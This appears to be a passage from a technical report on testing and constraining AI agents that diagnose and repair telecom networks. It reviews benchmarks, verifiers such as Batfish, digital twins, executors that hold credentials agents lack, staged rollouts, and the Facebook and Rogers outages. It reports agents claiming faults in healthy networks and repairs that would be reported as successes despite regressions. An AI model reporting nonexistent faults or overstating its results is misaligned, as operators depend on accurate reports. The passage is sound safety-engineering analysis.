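*CTBench* includes 19 tasks in which the most direct diagnostic command is unavailable and the agent has to work from indirect evidence. When Yan and colleagues restored the direct evidence, the number of tasks solved rose from 7 to 14 for GPT-5.5, from 3 to 9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 7 to 10 for Qwen3.7-Max. Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 either way. This comparison is cleaner than the one between mixed and uniform networks because the tasks were the same, but the figures are imprecise, with only 19 tasks and one attempt at each.

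Tickets can be wrong as well. NIKA can't test how agents handle a false report because every incident contains a fault, so an agent that always reported one would get a perfect detection score. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the quality of the tickets across 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks, five of which reproduce networks from public training labs. In 80 scenarios, the ticket describes a real fault accurately. In 48, there is a fault but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the other 72, the ticket reports a fault but the network is healthy.

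The researchers tested SADE, Claude Code and a simple agent with GPT-5. Each agent attempted every scenario three times. The researchers then rewrote the 72 false reports in several styles without changing the networks. The table shows the average of the three agents' results.

| Ticket | Network | Outcome score | Runs that ended without a diagnosis | Answers that reported a fault in a healthy network |
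|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Faulty | 0.932 | 2% | n/a |
| Blames the wrong device | Faulty | 0.957 | 0% | n/a |
| Gives the wrong cause | Faulty | 0.911 | 0% | n/a |
| False report in technical language | Healthy | 0.820 | 5% | 17% |
| False report, confident about the cause | Healthy | 0.820 | 9% | 16% |
| False report, vague and apologetic | Healthy | 0.675 | 11% | 31% |
| False report, unsure of the cause | Healthy | 0.638 | 19% | 35% |
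| The same, without names or addresses | Healthy | 0.497 | 22% | 47% |

User reports that blamed the wrong device or cause made little difference, because a real fault leaves evidence and the agents usually found it. On healthy networks, the agents often disproved the user's complaint but kept looking until they found a harmless anomaly, then reported it as the cause.

Tickets that confidently named a fault did less harm than vague ones. An agent can test a claim that a particular router port is failing, but it has nothing specific to test in a report that "the internet keeps cutting out."

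The scores leave out runs without a diagnosis, so they understate how often the agent fails. When given false reports in technical language, Claude Code gave no answer in 8% of runs and reported a fault in 11% of its answers, so it correctly found the network healthy in about 82% of all runs (0.92 × 0.89). When the ticket contained no names or addresses, it gave no answer in 49% of runs and reported a fault in 74% of its answers, so it was correct in only about 13% of all runs.

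SADE was steadier, but when given false reports in technical language, it reported a nonexistent fault in 24% of its answers, compared with 11% for Claude Code, which used the same model without the special procedure. The procedure helps SADE find real faults but also seems to give it more ways to find faults that don't exist. An operator who tested both agents only on broken networks would choose SADE without noticing this weakness.

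An agent that can change the network could cause a serious error if it blames healthy equipment. If an operator received 1,000 false reports in technical language each year, the average agent would make this mistake about 160 times. Many of the repairs might be harmless, but the example operator can tolerate only one serious error a year. The actual number of false reports is unknown, and Tseng and colleagues wrote their own tickets because real ones are hard to obtain.

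### What a language model's grades are worth

NIKA and *CTBench* compare agents' answers with known correct answers. In *FaulT-Bench*, agents explain their diagnoses in free text, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, grades the explanations. This lets agents describe the same fault in different words, but GPT-5-mini may grade some explanations wrongly. *FaulT-Bench* doesn't report a comparison with human graders.

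A result from another field suggests that the error could be large. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, reports that language models acting as judges had an agreement score of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One measure was how often agents claimed too much in their own reports, which a language model put at 32% and human graders at 49%.

The small differences in *FaulT-Bench* scores, such as 0.932 for accurate tickets and 0.957 for tickets that blame the wrong device, could therefore come from the grader. The fall to 0.497 is much harder to explain that way. The false-alarm rate is more dependable than the scores because each agent must state in a separate field whether there is a fault.

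### Testing a wider range

Operators can test agents on more kinds of network and report. NIKA's templates let a tester move a fault to another device, change the traffic or combine several faults. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) takes the correct answers from the running emulated network, so nobody has to write them by hand. This made it practical to do more than 24,000 test runs across ten models. *FaulT-Bench* suggests adding healthy networks and vague tickets, which are easy to produce.

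No operator can test every combination of network conditions. Four vendors, five protocols, three network sizes and three levels of telemetry quality give 180 combinations. Running 30,000 trials of each on the 50 emulators from the earlier example would take about two years. Operators have to spend most of their testing on combinations that are common or could do great harm, and treat the others as untested. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues also suggest stress-testing AI models on a digital twin under different network conditions and attacks, but acknowledge that generating test data to cover all possible inputs is hard.

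Operators should keep a separate score for each kind of task so that they can recalculate the overall success rate whenever the mix of tasks changes, as in the takeover example.

### Monitoring drift

An operator can detect a change in the mix of tasks by comparing the agent's current work with the work in its tests. In the takeover example, about 10 of every 100 tasks were originally rare. With that mix, the number would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance, so even 20 rare tasks in a batch of 100 would be good reason to investigate. The operator can make this check without knowing whether the agent handled the tasks correctly, which could take much longer to establish.

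*DRST* (2025) covers AI models that analyse the performance of software-based networks. It updates a model when recent data differs from the reference data by more than a threshold. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) compares both the inputs and the outputs of agents with a reference, and raises an alarm only if a difference persists. It then tries increasingly drastic remedies: adjusting how it scales the data, retraining on recent examples, switching to another model, and finally using fixed rules. The paper's emulation records only that the detector raised an alarm, and the choice of test, threshold and time window still needs study in deployment.

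Monitoring inputs can't reveal every kind of drift. If a software update reversed a router's preference between manual and OSPF routes, tickets and alarms would look the same, but the agent's usual repair would stop working. Monitoring outcomes is slow to reveal a change when errors are rare. If an agent's serious errors rose from one a year to two, the operator would need years of data to notice.

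### Retesting after updates

An operator often knows in advance when a model or a router's software will change, so it can retest the agent first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that an organisation write down which failures it won't accept, group its tests by risk, and run each test several times. The organisation would adopt a new model only if every group stayed within its limits. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter. Under its rules, a new model version immediately suspends the agent until the agent passes validation again, and organisations can't make exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers.

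An unchanged average doesn't show that a new version behaves like the old one. *RADE* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the share of test requests on which the two versions choose a different type of outcome:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the outcome a version chooses, such as answering, acting or sending the request to a person. Suppose the old and new versions each send 40 of the same 500 requests to an engineer, but only 28 requests are sent by both. The new version handles 12 requests that the old one sent to an engineer, and sends 12 that the old one handled. D is therefore 24/500, or 4.8%, even though both versions send the same number to an engineer. Engineers should first review the 12 requests that no longer reach them.

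This measure misses cases in which both versions act but make different changes, so the operator also has to check the resulting networks. The operator should also compare runs of the old version with each other, because agents vary between runs. In *FaulT-Bench*, an agent's score on the same scenario changed by at least 0.5 between passes in 8% of cases, without any update.

A full retest of 30,000 trials would take the example operator about four days. That is practical for a new model or new router software, but not after each of the 27 configuration changes it makes on an average day. The operator needs a rule for which network changes require a retest, such as a new vendor, a new protocol or a redesign of the core.

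### Knowing when to hand over

An agent could also report how confident it is and leave doubtful cases to an engineer. This works if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. An agent can lose calibration when the network changes. One that always reported 91.5% confidence would be perfectly calibrated before the takeover but overconfident afterwards, when it succeeds 81% of the time. To be useful, its confidence has to differ between common and rare tasks.

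Parra-Ullauri and colleagues say that AI models should indicate how uncertain their outputs are, but they don't test this. NIKA, *CTBench* and *FaulT-Bench* don't report whether agents' confidence matches their accuracy either, so there is little evidence that an operator could rely on an agent's confidence. Agreement between repeated runs could be used instead, but an agent that consistently makes the same mistake would appear certain.

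Ordinary software can enforce a simpler rule that requires a handover whenever conditions fall outside the range the operator tested the agent in. The software could check the vendor, the router's software version, the size of the affected area, the age of the telemetry, and whether anyone else is changing the same part of the network. It could also return a ticket that lacks names or addresses to its author and ask for details. *FaulT-Bench* suggests that asking would help, although its agents could not ask questions.

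After the takeover, suppose the operator lets the agent handle only common tasks. Out of 100 tasks, it attempts 60 and fails 3, compared with 19 failures if it attempted them all. If the software fails to recognise one rare task in ten, the agent also attempts 4 rare tasks, and the expected number of failures rises to 4.6, which is still far below 19. Engineers receive the other 36 tasks. Before the takeover, they would have received 9 under the same rule, so their workload has quadrupled while they are still learning the new equipment themselves.

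## What can be checked before a change reaches the network?

An operator can also check each change an agent proposes, however well the agent did in testing. The check applies to the proposed configuration, so it works the same way when the agent works on an unfamiliar vendor's equipment or runs on a new language model. It takes minutes, while a full retest of the agent takes days. Operators still need a good agent to propose useful repairs, because a checker can only reject harmful ones.

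### Checking the syntax

The simplest check is whether a configuration follows the rules of its format. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes an agent that lets people without training control a network in ordinary language. The agent writes configurations in YANG, a standard language for describing network settings, and other software converts them for a particular kind of switch. If a syntax checker finds an error, it returns a message and the model tries again.

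The researchers gave GPT-4o 13 requests from network operators, three times each. Only 33.3% of the outputs were valid YANG at first. With the checker's messages, the model corrected 87.5% of the errors within five attempts, which would make about 92% of the outputs valid. Human experts judged only 76.9% of the checked outputs fit to deploy. The others had inconsistent addresses, left out a device, or lacked a rule to block unwanted traffic. A syntax checker can't detect a missing rule, because the configuration is valid without it. To find such mistakes, the operator has to work out where traffic would go.

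### How a network verifier works

Network verifiers can check a change before it reaches the network, using only the configuration files. The best known, Batfish, is open source. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the 2015 paper by Ari Fogel and colleagues that introduced Batfish, reports many violations of three properties in the networks of two large universities. The universities' operators confirmed that most were configuration errors and fixed several within a day.

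A small invented network shows how Batfish works. It has three routers in a row, A, B and C. A hospital with addresses beginning 10.1 connects to A, a clinic with addresses beginning 10.2 connects to B, and the emergency exchange, with addresses beginning 10.9, connects to C. On its port facing B, router C has an access list, a series of rules for permitting or dropping packets. The router applies the first rule that matches:

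1. Drop packets from 10.2.
2. Permit all other packets.

The first rule once blocked an office that has since closed. The clinic now uses the office's addresses, so the rule stops it from reaching the emergency exchange. An agent finds the cause and replaces the list with a single rule, "permit packets from 10.2".

Batfish first parses the three configuration files into structured data about ports, addresses, routing settings and rules. It then translates the data into a vendor-independent model, which has to include default behaviour that doesn't appear in the files. For example, many routers drop any packet that no rule permits, so in the model the agent's list has two rules, one that permits packets from 10.2 and one that drops all others.

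Next, Batfish simulates how the routers exchange routes until their selected routes stop changing. This gives each router a forwarding table. For addresses beginning with 10.9, A sends packets to B, B sends them to C, and C delivers them. The agent's edit hasn't altered these tables.

Finally, Batfish follows packets through the tables and access lists and compares the outcome with the specifications. It handles packets in sets, because the hospital and the exchange have 65,536 possible addresses each, and checking all 4.3 billion pairs individually would be impractical. The condition "addresses beginning 10.1" concerns only the first 16 of an address's 32 bits, so 16 yes-or-no tests describe the whole set. Batfish stores such conditions as binary decision diagrams, graphs in which each node tests one bit. All the hospital's packets pass through A and B as one set. C permits only addresses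 beginning 10.2, and the hospital's begin 10.1, so C drops the entire set.

| Specification | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic can reach the emergency exchange | Fails | Holds |
| The hospital can reach the emergency exchange | Holds | Fails |

The agent has reconnected the clinic but cut off the hospital. The hospital's lost connection is a regression, meaning that a specification that held before the change now fails. If the agent had tested only the clinic's connection, it would have reported success. The right repair was to delete the first rule and keep the second.

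This kind of analysis is now practical for large networks. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish is about a thousand times faster than its first version and can analyse networks with thousands of nodes within minutes.

### How often a repair breaks something else

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich measured regressions with a benchmark called Cornetto. They generated working configurations for the layouts of real networks with 20 to 754 nodes. They then introduced one to eight faults drawn from 27 kinds, such as mismatched addresses on a link or a rule at the top of an access list that drops everything. They chose 77 combinations so that every feasible pair of kinds occurred together at least once, and tried each on a small,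 a medium and a large network, for a total of 231 scenarios.

Cornetto has four types of specification: traffic from a router must reach certain addresses, must not reach them, must pass through a named router on the way, or must divide across a given number of paths. Software used Batfish to derive these specifications from each working network, finding 12,700 on average.

The faults changed 0.44% of configuration lines on average and at most 6%, but they broke 6.8% of specifications on average and up to 49.8%. Operators therefore shouldn't assume an agent's edit is safe just because it is short.

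Let F be the number of broken specifications that a repair restores, U the number it leaves broken, and R the number of regressions. Cornetto's two main scores are

fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

In the three-router example, F is 1, U is 0 and R is 1, so both scores are 50%. If a fault breaks 20 specifications and a repair restores 15 of them but breaks 5 others, the fix score is 15/25, or 60%, and the regression rate is 5/25, or 20%. Those 5 regressions can be a much smaller share of the specifications that held before the repair. If 1,000 held, the share is 0.5%. An operator also can't compare the regression rate directly with a limit such as one serious error in 10,000 changes, because the rate doesn't measure the share of repairs that do harm.

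Protogeros and colleagues tested nine models, including these five:

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Networks fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

A full repair restores every broken specification and breaks no others. Claude 4.5 Opus achieved full repairs almost as often as GPT-5.2 and had less than half its regression rate, so an operator who ranked the models by fix score alone would overlook a good candidate. Newer models probably do better, but the researchers gave these models a complete list of the broken specifications, which an engineer often lacks.

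The models usually did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, even though it included thousands of irrelevant lines. This is probably because many settings are wrong only in relation to those on a neighbouring device. When a network had several faults, the models found a smaller share of them and often stopped after a partial repair.

### Giving the agent access to the verifier

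In those tests, each model had to write its repair in a single answer. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used the same 231 scenarios but let models work as agents, with up to 30 steps to read files and edit a copy of the configuration. This helped a good deal even before the agents could use the verifier. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2%, and its regression rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%.

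The researchers then let two of the models run the verifier during the repair. The verifier reported which specifications the agent had restored, which were still broken, and which the agent had newly broken.

| Model and conditions | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, with verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
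| Qwen3.5-9B, no verifier | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with verifier | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with verifier and all files supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

The verifier reduced regressions for both models, but GPT-5 mini also repaired less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the feedback made it edit more conservatively. The tools may also have contributed, because each check used one of the 30 steps and the undo command removed every edit since the last successful check, including any good ones. When the researchers supplied all the files at the start, GPT-5 mini didn't have to use steps to fetch them, and its fix score rose to 49.1% with no increase in regressions. So a capable model may be able to become safer without repairing less.

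Some of the drop could also be chance. With the verifier, GPT-5 mini had a slightly higher fix score with a limit of 20 steps (42.7%) than with 30, which the researchers think may be due to randomness. The reduction in regressions is more convincing because it appeared with limits of 10, 20 and 30 steps.

Even if the verifier caused the whole drop, a mission-critical network would probably still gain from it. With the verifier, GPT-5 mini restored about four fewer of every 100 specifications counted in the scores and broke about three fewer. Engineers already know about a fault that the agent fails to repair, but a regression cuts off customers whose service was working, and at first nobody may know.

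Some regressions remained because the verifier was only advisory. The agent could submit a repair despite a bad report, and if it ran out of steps, the software submitted whatever edits the agent had made. An operator can use the verifier as a gate that blocks any change with a regression. The regression rate on the listed specifications would then be zero, except for any regressions the verifier missed. However, a strict gate would also block an emergency repair that reconnected a thousand customers and disconnected one. Bilal and colleagues add that evidence about a verifier can justify such a gate without showing that an agent has used it successfully.

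The agents also received feedback on the same specifications that determined their scores. A live network has unlisted requirements too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the agents respected them.

### Trying the change on a digital twin

An operator can try a change on several kinds of copies of the network, including a verifier's model. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds.

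| Kind of copy | Fidelity | Size it can handle | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical model, as in Batfish | Low to medium | Large | Covers routes and access rules but no traffic |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Another tool must supply the layout and routes |
| Emulation with routers' own software | High | Small | Needs a lot of computing power |
| Physical copy | Highest | Smallest | Can reproduce only part of a network |

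Aether, a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, combines some of these in a digital twin. The twin contains a database of the network's equipment and settings, along with Batfish and tools that estimate delay and packet loss under a given load. Its developers plan to add emulation. Five agents built on GPT-4o use the twin to work out which devices a change will affect, plan suitable tests and run them. A person gives the final approval. The agents do not write the changes, so the results show only how well they check them.

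Two past incidents at a large internet provider show why a test should fit the change. In one, engineers moved a summary route to a router that had no routes to some of the addresses it covered. Other routers split traffic equally between this router and an older, working one, so half of the data flows were lost. A test with one flow would have missed the fault half the time, while a test with ten independent flows would have missed it only about once in 1,000 tries (0.5¹⁰). Aether's agents checked the routes directly, including whether routers had stopped advertising the ones the summary was meant to replace.

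In the other incident, two parts of the network exchanged routes through IS-IS, a protocol similar to OSPF. A wrong setting made each part accept its own routes back as if they were new, which created loops.

Auge and colleagues reproduced both incidents on a laboratory network of 25 routers. Aether rejected the faulty change in every run, and a run took about seven minutes. But the researchers knew what had gone wrong in each case. They had also extended Batfish to handle IPv6 addresses, summary routes and the exchange of routes between IS-IS processes, so the unmodified version probably couldn't have modelled either incident properly. Even then, in a quarter of the runs on the IS-IS incident, the agents' test plan left out the check that traffic could get from one end of the network to the other, though other tests caught the fault.

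The researchers also tested eight invented kinds of change, with a good and a bad version of each. Aether blocked 94% of the bad changes, but only 64% of the changes it blocked were bad. Out of 100 good and 100 bad changes, it would have blocked 94 bad ones and about 53 good ones:

94 / (94 + 53) = 0.64

Most changes in a live network are good, which makes the false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose the example operator's agent proposes 10,000 changes a year and 1 in 100 is harmful. At the same rates, Aether would block 94 of the 100 harmful changes and about 5,200 of the 9,900 good ones. Engineers would have to review about 15 blocked changes a day, fewer than 2% of them harmful, and might well start approving them without reading them.

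The false alarms may be fixable. In the incident tests, most came from the database-querying agent, which wrote faulty queries or misread the answers. Tests that used tools such as Batfish did much better. When Auge and colleagues counted only the test aimed at each change's main problem, precision on the invented changes rose from 64% to 89%, but an operator doesn't know in advance which test that is.

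Few systems both verify a configuration formally and test it on a copy of the network. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) compares nine earlier projects that apply language models to network configuration. By its count, one verifies configurations formally, six test them on an emulated or simulated network, and none does both. The paper's own system uses only verification, and the paper criticises simulation because it takes more computing power and can't guarantee that a configuration is correct. But a formal guarantee is reliable only if the model of the router is accurate, and an emulator that runs the vendor's software can reveal behaviour missing from the model. For a mission-critical network, it makes sense to use both.

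### Where the verifier's model falls short

Developers of the verifier Batfish must reproduce how each vendor's equipment behaves, including defaults such as the different rankings that Cisco and Huawei routers give to manual and OSPF routes. If they get a default wrong, Batfish may approve a harmful change. Protogeros and colleagues point out that verifiers cover a limited range of protocols and sometimes model them inaccurately. Their method for generating configurations comes from a 2021 paper, "Network verifiers need to be correct too!"

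An operator can test the verifier's model by comparing the forwarding tables it predicts for the current network with those on the live routers. If they differ, the operator shouldn't trust its predictions about a proposed configuration. This comparison covers only features the network already uses, so a change that introduces a new feature needs a trial on an emulator or spare equipment.

A verifier like Batfish also doesn't calculate load. In the earlier example of a hospital with two busy links, it would correctly find that the hospital still has a path after an agent shuts down one link, but it wouldn't detect that the other is overloaded. A simulation could detect the overload if the operator has a realistic estimate of the evening's traffic.

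Batfish can also miss temporary faults, because it calculates where traffic goes after the routers have settled. Suppose the agent in the three-router example writes a correct new list, which permits packets from 10.2 and then permits all others. The verifier approves it, but the agent's tool deletes the old list and enters the new rules one at a time. On some routers, the first rule takes effect immediately and the router drops everything else, so the hospital has no connection until the second rule arrives. If the tool fails between the two, the hospital stays cut off. Bilal and colleagues make the general point that after a good configuration is found, the operator must still deploy it without causing temporary disruption.

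Operators can verify the configuration after every command as well as at the end, or use equipment that applies a group of commands as a single step. Neither method covers the seconds or minutes when routers are still exchanging new routes. Asadli and colleagues suggest giving agents live routing tables and packet traces to help them diagnose temporary and performance faults. This data would help an agent already working on the network, but it can't show in advance what a change will do.

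The verifier may also check only the case where every link is working. An edit that removes a backup route breaks nothing until the main link fails, perhaps months later. Cornetto leaves such cases out, and in Aether's tests faulty backup paths were the hardest errors to catch, and only 60% of the changes containing them were blocked. An operator could repeat the check for each possible failure, but a network with 100 links has 100 single failures and 4,950 pairs. At a minute per check, those would take three and a half days on one machine. Some verifiers can prove a property for many failures at once, and an operator can also prioritize failures near the change or on routes that carry emergency calls.

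### Specifications that nobody has written

The verifier detected the mistake in the three-router network because someone had specified that the hospital must reach the emergency exchange. A real operator may have thousands of such requirements but have written down only a few.

Software can derive the rest of the specifications from the current network, as Cornetto does, but they will include the network's existing mistakes. If it derived them from the three routers before the repair, one would be "the clinic cannot reach the emergency exchange", and the correct repair would count as a regression. Protogeros and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a network they know is correct. An operator could start from the last configuration that worked, but it might date from before the clinic opened.

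A second approach is to compare the network before and after the change and list every difference in where traffic can go. Auge and colleagues use this method for several of Aether's tests. The comparison would catch the accidental path to the payment system in the earlier example, even though nobody had specified that the path shouldn't exist.

Someone still has to decide which differences are intended, and there can be many. Cornetto's faults changed 1,500 specifications on average. An operator could reduce this work by requiring the agent to state in advance which traffic its change will affect. For the clinic's repair, the statement would be "packets from 10.2 to 10.9". Ordinary software could then reject any change that affects other traffic. Even without a specification about the hospital, it would reject the agent's one-rule list because that list also affects packets from the hospital.

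This rule doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the request, because its statement and its change will contain the same mistake. An agent that misread the earlier request to "keep the hospital's traffic separate" could declare the wrong change, carry it out exactly and still pass. A person should therefore compare the statement with the original request. This is much easier than reviewing several routers' configurations, because the statement is one sentence about traffic.

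### When the checker itself fails

In October 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, had an outage after a bug kept its audit tool from stopping a dangerous command. Engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres, when someone issued the command to assess how much capacity was available. It took down every backbone connection and cut off data centres around the world (Facebook, 2021).

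According to Communications of the ACM, Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers the addresses behind names like facebook.com, could then no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the BGP routes that other networks used to reach them. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet couldn't find them. Facebook never disclosed the exact command, the audit tool or the bug, so other operators can't check whether their own tools have the same fault.

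No language model was involved, but an operator that relies on a verifier to control an agent depends on the same kind of safeguard. The command was supposed to measure capacity, and an operator might have let an agent use a tool for measuring capacity without approval. Whether a tool requires approval should depend on what its commands can do to the network, whatever their purpose.

The earlier calculation that multiplied an agent's error rate by a checker's miss rate assumed the checker was working properly. A bug like Facebook's can make it let through every command of a certain kind. To find such bugs, an operator can regularly send the checker changes that it must reject, such as one that disables every backbone link on a digital twin, and repeat the test after each update to the checker. The tests should include commands that the checker doesn't recognise and networks too large for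 it to finish checking in time.

The software that applies changes should also block them whenever the checker crashes, times out or returns an incomplete result. This rule could delay an urgent repair, because the outage being repaired may also have disabled the checker. Engineers therefore need a way to bypass the checker in an emergency, using credentials that the agent doesn't have.

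## What keeps an agent within limits while it runs?

Some faults appear only when a change reaches the routers or base stations, even if it passed every check. Operators therefore also need limits that apply while the agent works, enforced by ordinary software that the agent can't alter.

### Separating the proposal from its execution

In the architecture that Zhang and colleagues propose, the language model proposes changes but has no password for the equipment. It sends each change request in a fixed format to a separate program, here called the executor, which holds the credentials, accepts only requests that have passed every required step, and carries them out. Bilal and colleagues call this boundary the "verification wall".

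A loose approval can let an unverified change through. An approval should cover the exact text of a change, so that the executor refuses the request if the agent edits even one value afterwards. The executor should also refuse if someone has altered that part of the network since the check, because the verifier's result is then based on an outdated state. After applying a change, the executor should read the settings back from the equipment, since a command can fail halfway.

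Bilal and colleagues add budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk. When a budget runs out, or observations keep contradicting each other, a stop rule sends the case to an engineer. They point out that these rules guarantee the agent will stop only if every pass through its loop uses some of a budget. Otherwise, an agent that kept submitting empty plans could run forever. The risk budget is the highest acceptable probability that a change breaks a policy or specification. The operator has to estimate that probability from independent tests instead of taking it from the language model. The procedure is a proposed design, and none of the systems in their survey implements it as written.

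### One change, step by step

An agent investigates calls that drop as phones move between cells. It proposes changing a setting on 400 base stations so that phones switch to the neighbouring cell sooner.

| Step | What happens | A fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits the exact settings, the list of base stations, the expected effect and the conditions for undoing the change | A plan too vague to check |
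| Authorisation | The executor confirms that this agent may change this setting on these base stations | A change outside the agent's job, such as an edit to a router |
| Risk rating | A written policy rates the harm the change could do and decides which checks it needs | A dangerous change on the fast route |
| Checks and approval | Software tests the settings, and a person approves them if the rating requires it | An illegal value or a misunderstood request |
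| First deployment | The executor changes 4 base stations | A fault that appears only with real phones |
| Monitoring | Software compares dropped calls with earlier figures and with similar base stations that still have the old setting | A change that makes the service worse |
| Wider rollout or rollback | The executor continues to 40 base stations and then 400, or restores the old setting | A fault that appears only at scale |

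Engineers call the first deployment a canary. How reliably it exposes a harmful change depends on how many calls it handles. If each of the four base stations handles 500 calls an hour and normally drops 0.5% of them, they drop about 30 calls in total over three hours. A change that doubled the drop rate would raise this to about 60. If the executor rolls back whenever it counts 43 or more dropped calls, it will catch the doubling about 99% of the time and undo a harmless change less than 2% of the time.

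Smaller effects take much longer to find. The operator needs roughly 180,000 calls to distinguish a 10% increase in dropped calls from chance. Collecting that many takes almost four days at 4 base stations but less than an hour at 400. The operator can therefore reasonably look for large faults in the first stage and smaller ones as the rollout grows. The stages should also include a busy hour, because a setting that works at three in the morning may fail in the evening.

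Emergency calls are too rare for this method. If one call in 1,000 is an emergency call, the four base stations carry about two an hour, so an hour without a failure is almost no evidence that emergency calls are getting through. The operator has to place test calls instead.

Stopping halfway through a change can also be unsafe. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a car safety standard, ISO 21448, under which engineers define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. If the agent fails after changing settings on 40 base stations, phones at the boundary move between cells with different settings. The executor needs a prewritten instruction, which it can follow without the language model, to either leave the 40 stations as they are or restore their previous settings.

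### The Rogers outage

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian telecom regulator CRTC, traces the Rogers outage of 8 July 2022 to a deleted filter. The operator was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted the filter from the distribution routers, which connect the access networks to the core, to tidy up the configuration. The filter had limited which BGP routes those routers passed into OSPF. Without it, they passed on full BGP routing tables, and the core routers ran out of memory and processing power. The core began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day.

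Rogers first rated the work as high-risk. Its rating algorithm lowered the rating as earlier changes succeeded, to medium for later changes and to low for the one that deleted the filter. The low rating allowed staff to make that change without extra scrutiny, higher approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners concluded that the low rating went against industry practice, which treats changes to routing filters as high-risk.

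Unlike the steps of a staged rollout, the seven phases were different changes. When an agent applies one setting to 4 base stations, the result is evidence about the next 40. But five successful upgrade phases are poor evidence about how deleting a filter will go, because none of them touched it. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes would have been weak evidence, since a process that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

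An operator could easily repeat this mistake with an agent, because an agent that makes 27 changes a day builds up successful changes much faster than Rogers' staff did. The risk rating should depend on the worst damage a change could do, and a good record shouldn't lower it. Rogers has since adopted a new algorithm that would have rated the deletion as high-risk. Xona Partners approve of the algorithm but warn that it is complex and that Rogers can only learn how well it works by using it.

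Deploying the change to a single distribution router first, as a canary, might not have helped, because OSPF routers pass on each other's announcements and a flood from that router could have reached the whole core. A canary limits the harm only if the effects of the change stay local, which is more often true of a radio setting than of a routing rule.

According to Xona Partners, a limit on how much routing data the core routers would accept could have prevented the failure, but Rogers hadn't configured one. Such a limit is especially useful with agents because it doesn't depend on an engineer, an agent or a checker judging the change correctly. Rogers has since added this protection, and the CRTC concluded in *Telecom* (2024), a letter to the company, that Rogers' measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

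### When rollback is impossible

In principle, Rogers could have restored the filter within minutes. But its engineers reached the routers through a management network that depended on the core, so they lost access when the core failed. They couldn't read the routers' error logs, and many couldn't phone each other because their phones used Rogers' network. The company had to send technicians to sites and deliver SIM cards from other operators. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

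An agent would have had the same problem. If it runs in a data centre and reaches the routers through the network it manages, a bad change can cut off the agent along with everyone else. The operator needs a separate path to the equipment. Rogers has since built one, a management network with backup connections from other companies.

A router can also roll back a change without a connection. It applies the change provisionally and restores its previous configuration if no confirmation arrives within, say, ten minutes. Rogers hadn't set this up on its core or distribution routers, and Xona Partners consider it unclear whether it would have helped with the distribution routers. Restoring the filter would have stopped the flood, but the crashed core routers might still have needed repair. The rollback also won't happen if the agent confirms too early, so the executor should send the confirmation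 only after the monitoring checks have passed.

Operators need to know which change to undo, as well as having access to undo it. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, and two of them looked like possible causes of the failure. Technicians first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, although the distribution routers were causing the trouble. Xona Partners recommend limiting the number of changes in one window. For agents, this means the executor should space out changes that could affect the same service, even when each has passed its checks.

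Some effects remain after an operator restores the old configuration. When a mobile network recovers, millions of phones try to register at once and can overload it again. Rogers learned this in an April 2021 outage, so in 2022 it let phones reconnect gradually. An operator that counts only the time it takes to restore a setting will underestimate how long its customers are without service.

Other actions have no reverse command. If an agent deletes subscriber records or replaces encryption keys without keeping the old ones, restoring the router settings doesn't bring them back. A later change may also depend on the one that an engineer wants to undo, and undoing a change can't recover an emergency call that failed because of it. The executor can make some of these actions reversible by splitting them up, for example by disabling a record for a month before deleting it. Where that isn't possible,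 the operator should treat the action as high-risk, however small it looks. The executor also shouldn't start a change until it has confirmed that a usable copy of the old state exists.

### A language model above a controller

Staged rollout suits changes that can wait for hours, but it is too slow for radio capacity, which software has to reassign many times a second as phones move. For this task, Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein put a language model above a conventional controller in a design they call Symbiotic Agents.

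The controller gives a group of users a share of a cell's radio capacity, from 0 to 100%, and adjusts it to reach a target data rate:

new share = current share + K × (target rate − measured rate)

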